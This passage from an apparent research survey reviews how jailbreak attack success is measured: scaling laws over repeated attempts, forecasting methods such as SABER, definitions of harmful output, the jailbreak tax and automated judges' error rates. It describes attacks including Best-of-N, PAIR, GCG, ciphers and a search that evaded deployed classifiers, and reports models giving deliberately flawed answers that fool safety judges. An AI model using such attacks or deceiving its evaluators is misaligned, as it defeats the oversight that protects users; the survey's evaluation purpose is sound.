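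None of the main tests in this section includes that risk. Hughes and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *BrowseSafe++* all give the attacker a limited number of attempts, and a failure uses up one attempt but can't end the search. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Gemini's defenses outside the model. The success rates from these tests describe an attacker who is never caught, which is realistic for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, where no provider is watching.

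On a monitored service, account bans should work best against attacks that usually fail many times before they succeed, such as Best-of-N with 10,000 attempts. They would help much less against the half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 that came at the first step. Bans may also fail to stop prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page often can't see why the instructions failed, but may be able to test them first on a separate copy of the same agent and publish only the version that works.

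## Can success after thousands of attempts be predicted from a small test?

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests can take 1.59 million calls to the model, which few testers can afford. It would be much cheaper to make 100 attempts at each request and use the results to calculate how many more requests would succeed within 10,000 attempts.

Hughes and colleagues found a regularity in their Best-of-N results that makes such a forecast look possible. For most models, the negative logarithm of ASR at N fell roughly as a power of N:

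−log(ASR at N) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b differ between models and between text, images and audio. When an attack has already succeeded on most requests, −log(ASR at N) is close to the share of requests on which it has still failed. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies that share by about 10⁻ᵇ, which is about half if b is 0.3.

### Where the power law comes from

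Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that no single request should follow this pattern. If each attempt at a request has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, an exponential that eventually falls much faster than any power law. When p is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the Best-of-N data and on language models' repeated attempts at 128 math problems. Each request and each problem followed its own exponential, although the averages followed power laws.

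This happens because requests differ enormously in their chance of being broken on each attempt. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N. Suppose half of all requests have a chance below 10%, a quarter below 1%, an eighth below 0.1%, and so on. Then roughly a quarter of requests will remain unbroken after 100 attempts and an eighth after 1,000. Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, so b is about 0.3.

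Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Only the very hard requests matter at large N, because a request with a 25% chance per attempt will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, as will one with a 75% chance.

This also explains an exception in the Best-of-N data, where the ASR of Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

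The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as on the model. A tester who dropped the hardest requests would get a steeper curve from the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks to have a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in neat patterns.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the obvious forecasting method, extending a straight line through the measured rates on logarithmic axes, works badly. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are linked. Some points are noisier than others, and the early part of the curve may not have settled into a power law. In the paper's tests, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%.

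They instead estimated how the chances vary across requests and calculated the curve from that. SABER, a method from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, turns the same kind of fit into a short formula. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives it as follows.

1. Assume that the requests' chances of success per attempt, θ, follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to θᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹. Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so α plays the role of the exponent b.
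2. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes, k. Under the assumption, the probability of k successes is C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. Choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Average the chance of N failures, (1 − θ)ᴺ, over the Beta distribution. For large N this gives 1 − ASR at N ≈ c × N⁻ᵅ, where c depends on α and β.
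4. Write the same equation for the n attempts already made and divide one by the other. The constant c cancels, which leaves

ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)ᵅ

Suppose an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fit gives an α of 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share falls from 60% to 60% × 0.1⁰·³, or about 30%, so the forecast ASR is 70%. At 10,000 attempts it is 85%. A larger α would make success grow faster. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula gives the opposite.)

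The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 400,000 attempts per request. This estimate is much less certain than the forecast ASRs. It would be 2.1 million if α were 0.25 and 120,000 if α were 0.35, while the same change in α would only move the forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts from 81% to 88%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

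Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks. One makes random changes to the text, as in Best-of-N. ADV-LLM is a trained model that writes a string to add to the request, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two judges scored every answer, giving 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR at 1,000, then forecast it from 100 of those attempts drawn at random.

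The baseline was the simpler formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − k/n)ᴺ, which assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points across the 12 results in the paper's table, although the paper's introduction gives it as 1.25. The baseline's average error was 12.04 points.

In six of the combinations the true ASR was above 97%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too low. The other six are a harder test:

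| Attack and target | Judge | True ASR at 1,000 | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | Language model | 72.2% | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | Language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
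| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 92.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

On these six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points, compared with 17.3 for the baseline. SABER is clearly the better method, but it forecast only ten times further than the tester had measured. Its forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

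In one case in the table, the attack that is weaker at first ends up well ahead. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM has the higher success rate on a single attempt, roughly 27% compared with 15% for random changes under the fitted distributions. But random changes overtake ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts they lead by 93% to 75%. ADV-LLM has an α of 0.16, so making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of its unbroken requests unbroken. For random changes, α is 0.37 and that share is 43%.

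A tester with a fixed budget usually does better by adding requests than by repeating the same few. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues suggest always making the next attempt at the request with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest requests determine the curve. This worked well on synthetic data, but they had difficulty isolating the benefit on real data.

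### When success rises faster than a power law

At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. When they repeatedly sampled answers to plain requests, the unbroken share fell as a power law. When they added strings produced by the GCG or AutoDAN attacks, it could fall exponentially at large N. Their formula covers both cases:

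1 − ASR at N ≈ C × N⁻ᵇ × e^(−μN)

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have chances of success per attempt arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a chance above some positive minimum, μ is greater than 0 and the exponential eventually dominates.

Suppose this minimum is 0.1%, which makes μ about 0.001. The exponential factor is then 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. Its effect would be barely visible in a test with 100 attempts, but it would make a forecast for 10,000 badly wrong. In the earlier example, SABER would forecast an ASR of 85% when the attack would break essentially every request.

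The change doesn't happen for every model. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed from the power law, while a stronger model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli suggests instead that the exponential part may come from the limited size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once an attacker has made many more attempts than that request needs, the curve must fall exponentially, even if harder requests exist outside the list. The result may therefore hold only for the benchmark, not for requests in general.

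Biroli also rejects the constant exponent. In Biroli's model, the chances follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as N grows. With the values fitted to Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rises from about 0.5 at 100 attempts to about 1.5 at 10,000. About 0.4% of requests would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, compared with 3.7% if the exponent stayed at 0.5. A rising exponent could also explain why SABER's forecasts tended to be too low.

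Biroli's forecasts from 100 altered versions of each prompt held up at 10,000 versions, with two different judges and on prompts left out of the fit. But most of the fits used 300 answers per version, or 30,000 per prompt, which is three times as many as in the attack they forecast. The results therefore support the model more than they show a way to test with fewer answers.

A judge's mistakes can bend the curve in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as harmful, every request appears to have at least a 0.1% chance of success, and with enough attempts they will all seem to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in their test of repeated plain requests. The 50% success rate described earlier came from a language-model judge. The rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, and about 42% in an informal review by hand.

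### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

SABER estimates how many requests will succeed after more attempts. A related problem arises when a model answers millions of different prompts, because a small test may miss the few that reliably produce harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

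They start by estimating, for each prompt in a small test, the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ A × ψ + B

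Jones and colleagues fit A and B to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying this factor twice more gives a chance of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

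In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% were this close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Fitting a curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method.

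Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. A model can word the same harmful information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing the term.

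The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who change their prompts in response to the model. Because each forecast is based on ten prompts, one unusual prompt can shift it considerably.

### Requests that may never succeed

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of success, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If some requests can never succeed, it will eventually be too high. Feng and colleagues give a corrected formula in an appendix. If a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the rest follow a Beta distribution, then

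ASR at N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − c × N⁻ᵅ)

Suppose again that an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts, but 30% of the requests are unbreakable and the other 70% have an α of 0.3. The ASR would be 55% at 1,000 attempts and 62% at 10,000, compared with the 70% and 85% forecast earlier. Fitting a single Beta distribution to these results would lower α and reduce the error at first, but the forecast would still eventually exceed the maximum possible ASR of 70%.

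A small test can't measure π reliably. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, and an unbreakable request will always fail them all. Feng and colleagues found that the Beta distribution passed statistical tests in nine of their 12 combinations. In some of the others, too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. But passing these statistical tests mostly shows that the distribution fits the requests that sometimes succeed, while the forecast depends on those that haven't succeeded yet.

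Filters can stop a particular attack from ever succeeding on a request, as LlamaGuard-3 did for most requests when Zhang and colleagues kept resending one fixed prompt.

For models without a filter, the best evidence comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each, and once with each model always choosing its most probable next word.

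| Model | Requests broken, one attempt | Requests broken, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Three of the models look almost equally safe after one attempt, but their attack success rates range from 27% to 74% after 10,000. On Olmo-3-7B, 82% of the requests never succeeded. Some of these may never succeed, however many times they are repeated, while others may have a chance well below one in 10,000 per attempt. Even a test this large is too small to distinguish the two.

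Angell and colleagues also use a statistical method called importance sampling to measure such small chances with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of 1% under the altered model and 0.0001% under the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The average over all samples estimates the original model's chance of giving a harmful answer.

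This method can estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It could give SABER or the method of Jones and colleagues better information about the hardest requests. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording could change a request's chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

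All the methods based on repeated sampling assume that a request's chance of success stays the same on every attempt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from failed attempts, and Biroli's model excludes PAIR and GCG for the same reason. A forecast from 100 random rewordings therefore can't predict what PAIR would achieve, let alone a technique nobody has tried. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* includes attacks that revise their prompts, along with three other kinds. It fits the results with a saturating exponential instead of a power law, so the curve levels off as the attacker uses more computing power.

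## What should count as a harmful response?

Every rate and forecast so far depends on which responses count as successes, and researchers define success very differently. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the criteria of seven jailbreak papers. One criterion counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Others depend on whether the response answers the request, how harmful it is, or whether it breaks a company's usage policy.

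The table orders the possible lines from easiest to hardest to pass. The examples are invented responses to a request for help building a phishing website.

| Line | A response that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Repeats the request in other words |
| Apparent compliance | Agrees to help, then explains what phishing is |
| Relevant and specific content | Gives code for the site, but the code doesn't work |
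| Correct content | Gives working code to someone who could easily have found it elsewhere |
| Real help | Gives working code to someone who couldn't have managed without it |

The third response would count as harmful under HarmBench's criteria, which allow buggy code. A tester who required working code would find fewer attack paths in the same log.

### Responses without a refusal

The simplest check searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with this check and with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The percentages are based on 50 requests to each of three models.

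| Attack | No refusal phrase | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight under one threshold for harm and last under the other. The researchers read the final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Persuasion rises from seventh to first.

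The phrase search can miss successes too. On Vicuna, the persuasion attack passed the stricter test for all 50 requests but passed the phrase search for only 46. In the other four cases, the model presumably gave a useful answer along with an apology or a warning.

### Specific and convincing answers

The stricter test in that comparison comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The team built it because they doubted the success rates near 100% in many jailbreak papers. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Several other jailbreaks gave similar results.

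They reasoned that a model gives useful help only if it is both willing and able to, so their score combines the two:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5, so this answer falls just short.

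Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the PAIR attack overstated it by 0.15. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both off by about 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it ranked higher tended to be the ones that people found less useful.

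Souly and colleagues chose benchmark questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish. This choice also limits what the benchmark can show. A successful attack means the model released information it should have withheld, but the attacker could have found that information anyway.

Researchers still use StrongREJECT's scoring rules, often with a newer model as the judge, but they have found problems with them. Huang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks fill responses with irrelevant text, such as role-play dialogue, which distorts the ratings. Their system extracts the passages relevant to the request and judges only those. It counts an attack as successful only if the model interprets the request correctly and answers it completely. They reason that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests it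 would otherwise answer in full, so an attack fully succeeds only when it gets the full answer.

That is a sensible test of whether an attack has undone the safety training, but it can miss harm. An attacker may need only one missing detail, or may collect the parts of an answer over several attempts. For attacks that take several turns, Huang and colleagues judge only the last response, so harmful details from earlier turns don't count. An attacker can also ask the model to elaborate on its first answer, and the toolkit behind *AI Security Leaderboard* includes standard follow-up messages that do this.

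### How much a severity grade removes

Zhang and colleagues measured how a stricter standard for harm changes the results of their programming-task attack on models that used the self-check SAGE. They again made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and they graded every successful answer on three levels: it alludes to the harmful task, describes it in general terms, or gives specific details useful for carrying it out.

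| Model | Requests broken, any level | Requests broken, top level | 95% interval for the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 | 13 to 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 | 3 to 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 | 0 to 3 |

Under the higher cutoff, almost two-thirds of the broken requests on Llama and Qwen no longer count as broken, and nearly all of those on Gemma drop out. The models stay in the same order, so the choice of cutoff here mainly affects how bad the problem looks.

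The top-level counts are lower bounds because the researchers graded only answers that their first judge had marked as harmful. The counts also depend on the number of attempts. Gemma produced only 22 successful answers for its 15 broken requests, so at least eight of those requests had a single answer to grade. More attempts might well have produced more detailed answers to some of these requests.

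A stricter definition of a harmful response can have an even larger effect on the number of universal jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts a variant as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in a domain, and its minimum standard concerns "operational compliance" with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose a variant succeeds on 90% of requests under a loose definition, but half of those answers lack useful detail. If the definition required that detail, the variant's success rate would fall to 45% and it would no longer count as universal.

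### Correct answers and the jailbreak tax

A specific, convincing answer can still be wrong. Checking this directly is difficult for something like a weapon design, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned to questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse math or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

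Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the attack's success at getting them. To find how often an attacker gets a correct answer, a tester has to multiply jailbroken accuracy by the share of questions answered. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, an attack with a 50% tax lowers its accuracy to 40%. If the attack gets the model to answer 90% of questions, the attacker receives correct answers to 36% of all the questions asked.

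The tax varied widely between attacks, often even between those with similar success rates. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school math problems. Under PAIR the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were correct. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance caused almost no loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewording math problems to involve subjects such as bombs. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. As a control, they reworded the same problems to involve unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, so strange wording alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

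Jailbreaks seem to be reducing the quality of a model's help by less and less, so a developer might take less comfort from the fact that an attacker who gets past the defenses would receive worse help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. Those models are several releases old, so the newest ones may lose even less.

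Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend across Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The difference may be due to the attacks used. The heaviest losses in 2025 came from attacks that use another model to rewrite the prompt. A stronger target can't recover details lost in the rewriting, though the researchers did tell TAP's rewriting model to leave the question intact. Most of the 2026 jailbreaks are ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

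The most worrying result concerns Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string to put in front of the request. It got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and the three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Some complex ciphers also evaded the classifiers fairly often, but with them the models lost about a third of their accuracy. Evasion here means only that the classifier didn't block the exchange, which is close to the lowest line in the first table. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume the loss would be similar on harmful ones.

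Multiple-choice questions may also understate how much a jailbreak reduces performance on long tasks. If a jailbroken model keeps 92.3% of its normal accuracy on each step, it will finish a task of ten independent steps only 45% as often as usual. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, but they call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

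If a tester doesn't count clumsy answers as harmful, a weak model with no real defenses can look safe, and its stronger successor may answer the same attacks competently. This is a reason to record a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The jailbreak tax concerns answers that are wrong because the model got confused. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answer harmful requests with responses that sound harmful but contain deliberate, subtle errors. All the tested judges that read only the response wrongly scored these fakes as successful attacks. More capable models wrote better fakes, so this problem worsens as models improve, while the jailbreak tax shrinks.

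According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, StrongREJECT was among the judges that failed, even with GPT-5-mini doing the rating. That is unsurprising, because a good fake is specific and convincing. The researchers instructed the models to write flawed answers for this test, according to the same summary, so the test shows that judges can't detect fakes but doesn't measure how many published successes are fake. In a separate test, more than 80 models had to choose between a refusal, a fake and real help. Grok-3 rarely chose the fake and Grok-4 often did, so a tester can't assume that related models behave alike.

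Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. An outside tester can't use these probes on a closed model without the developer's help.

Developers could use fake answers to waste an attacker's time. *Training with Honeypots* describes safety training that uses responses judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical value. On average, fewer attacks succeeded against the trained models, and the harmful-looking answers they still gave were less useful. An ordinary success rate would show only the first improvement.

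### A rubric for each request

General questions about specificity or harm leave the judge to work out what an answer must contain to fulfill the request. A rubric written for that request lists these requirements in advance. For a phishing email, it might require a believable sender, a reason to act quickly and a link to click. A judge can then check each item without being an expert, and a long, confident answer without the link fails. Readers can also see which part was missing.

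The total score can still mislead. If a task has ten steps and each is essential, an answer with nine of them scores 90% but doesn't work, so the rubric has to mark which items are essential. A rubric can also penalize an answer that reaches the goal in a way the rubric's writer didn't think of. Huang and colleagues make a similar objection to the benchmark GuidedBench, whose handwritten guidelines for every question they consider restrictive for open-ended requests.

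Rubrics take a lot of work, and those for the most dangerous requests are themselves hazardous. Testers may have to keep secret a detailed list of what a correct weapon design must contain, and then outsiders can't check where they drew the line between harmful and harmless responses. Prompt-injection tests such as AgentDojo avoid this problem because a program checks what the agent did, so nobody has to judge whether an answer would have been useful.

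### Help that makes a difference

Even a correct and complete answer may change nothing if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Uplift is the difference the model makes:

Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with other available tools

Suppose 10% of novices could complete a harmful task with a search engine, and 12% could with both a search engine and a jailbroken model. The uplift is two percentage points, even if the jailbreak works on every request. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

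Uplift also depends on who is asking. An expert may be able to fix a flawed answer, while a novice may fail even with a correct one because it assumes skills the novice lacks. To measure uplift properly, testers would have to give similar people the same task with and without the model, but they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. They can substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, but then they have to show that the skills are similar.

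Nikolić and colleagues also note that most testers lack the expertise to judge whether a harmful answer is any good, and that a language model acting as judge may lack it too. Outsiders usually have no access to a version of the model without safety training, so they can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the jailbreak or the model's own limits. The researchers suggest that developers give outsiders access to such versions, so they could at least directly measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

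## How often are automated judges wrong, and how do their errors add up?

Once testers have decided what counts as harmful, a judge has to apply that definition to thousands of responses. A judge can mark a harmless response as harmful, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses the judge marks as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses it catches, and precision is the share of the responses it marks as harmful that are actually harmful.

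In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four automated judges with human annotators on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, which its developers trained for this task. The other three were small chat models that Gao instructed to act as judges. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | ASR it would report |
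|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore produce a published attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models had good precision but missed most of the harm. Gao didn't tune the instructions, and larger chat models would probably do better.

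Gao then added harmless text, such as an opening sentence of refusal, to harmful responses that each judge had caught. At least one of four such additions changed the verdict on 57% of the responses for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and all 16 for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 3.4% for HarmBench's classifier. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after resolving their disagreements, found that every response was still harmful. In two cases, the added refusal had misled one of them too. Real jailbroken answers sometimes include an apology or a warning, so this weakness can lower an ASR even when nobody is trying to fool the judge.

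Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. WildGuard did best, missing 2% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagging 12% of the harmless ones. When the researchers put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard missed every harmful one. HarmBench's classifier withstood that change, but its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as the researchers appended increasingly long harmless text. Gao's finding that this classifier resists harmless framing may therefore hold only for short additions. Retelling the responses as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 36%, which is a concern for any test that includes role-play attacks.

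### Why the audits disagree

The worst results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. A version of the StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people labeled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. The people considered 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were false. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.)

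The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. For example, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the cutoff between harmful and harmless wouldn't have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

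These figures don't show how accurate the judges are on a whole log of responses. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set, and the researchers left out the refusals that any judge would recognize. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 harmless responses and StrongREJECT flags 50 of them. If another judge wrongly flags half of those 50 and 1% of the other 950, its false-positive rate is 50% on the flagged responses but only about 3.5% on all 1,000. The set also contains none of the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't be used to measure recall over the whole log.

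The research organization FAR.AI reports a much lower false-positive rate in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its evaluator uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully each response complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a rubric for that request it fulfills. A response counts as a success only if all three scores reach their cutoffs. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the evaluator by labeling 600 responses from four commercial models. The evaluator had flagged 8 of the 354 responses they labeled harmless (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 they labeled harmful (23.6%).

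The relabeling behind those figures could only lower the evaluator's error count. Under the original human labels, the evaluator had 10 false positives among 340 harmless responses and 74 misses among 260 harmful ones. Reviewers who weren't shown the earlier verdicts then relabeled the 84 responses on which the evaluator had disagreed with the human labels. They reversed 18 of those labels, and each reversal removed one of the evaluator's errors. The team didn't recheck the 516 agreements, some of which could be shared mistakes.

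The audits also use different definitions and different kinds of judge. Requiring three high scores prevents false positives but causes more misses. FAR.AI's labelers wanted operational detail, while Schwinn and colleagues' labelers counted partial compliance as harmful. The choice of responses may matter even more, as results for the same HarmBench classifier suggest:

| Responses | False-positive rate | Recall |
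|---|---|---|
| Gao, 596 responses | 16% | 97% |
| Eiras and colleagues, 100 responses | 22% | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues, the same 100 retold as stories | 14% | 64% |
| Biroli, 4 million responses | about 0.06% | 30% or less |

The last row comes from Biroli's test with 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests. Two classifiers, HarmBench's and Granite Guardian, scored every answer, and Biroli labeled a sample of 500 by hand. The table's false-positive rate is an estimate for the full set based on that sample. Most of the 4 million answers were presumably refusals, which are easy to judge, and this would explain the low rate.

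Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on responses that nobody flagged. Biroli read 96 answers that both classifiers had passed, not counting four unclear ones, and found three harmful. If the same share of all 3.8 million such answers were harmful, the classifiers would have missed about 119,000, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. This estimate is very rough because the 95% interval for that share runs from 1% to 9%, but even at 1%, they would have missed more than they caught.

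### How false positives accumulate

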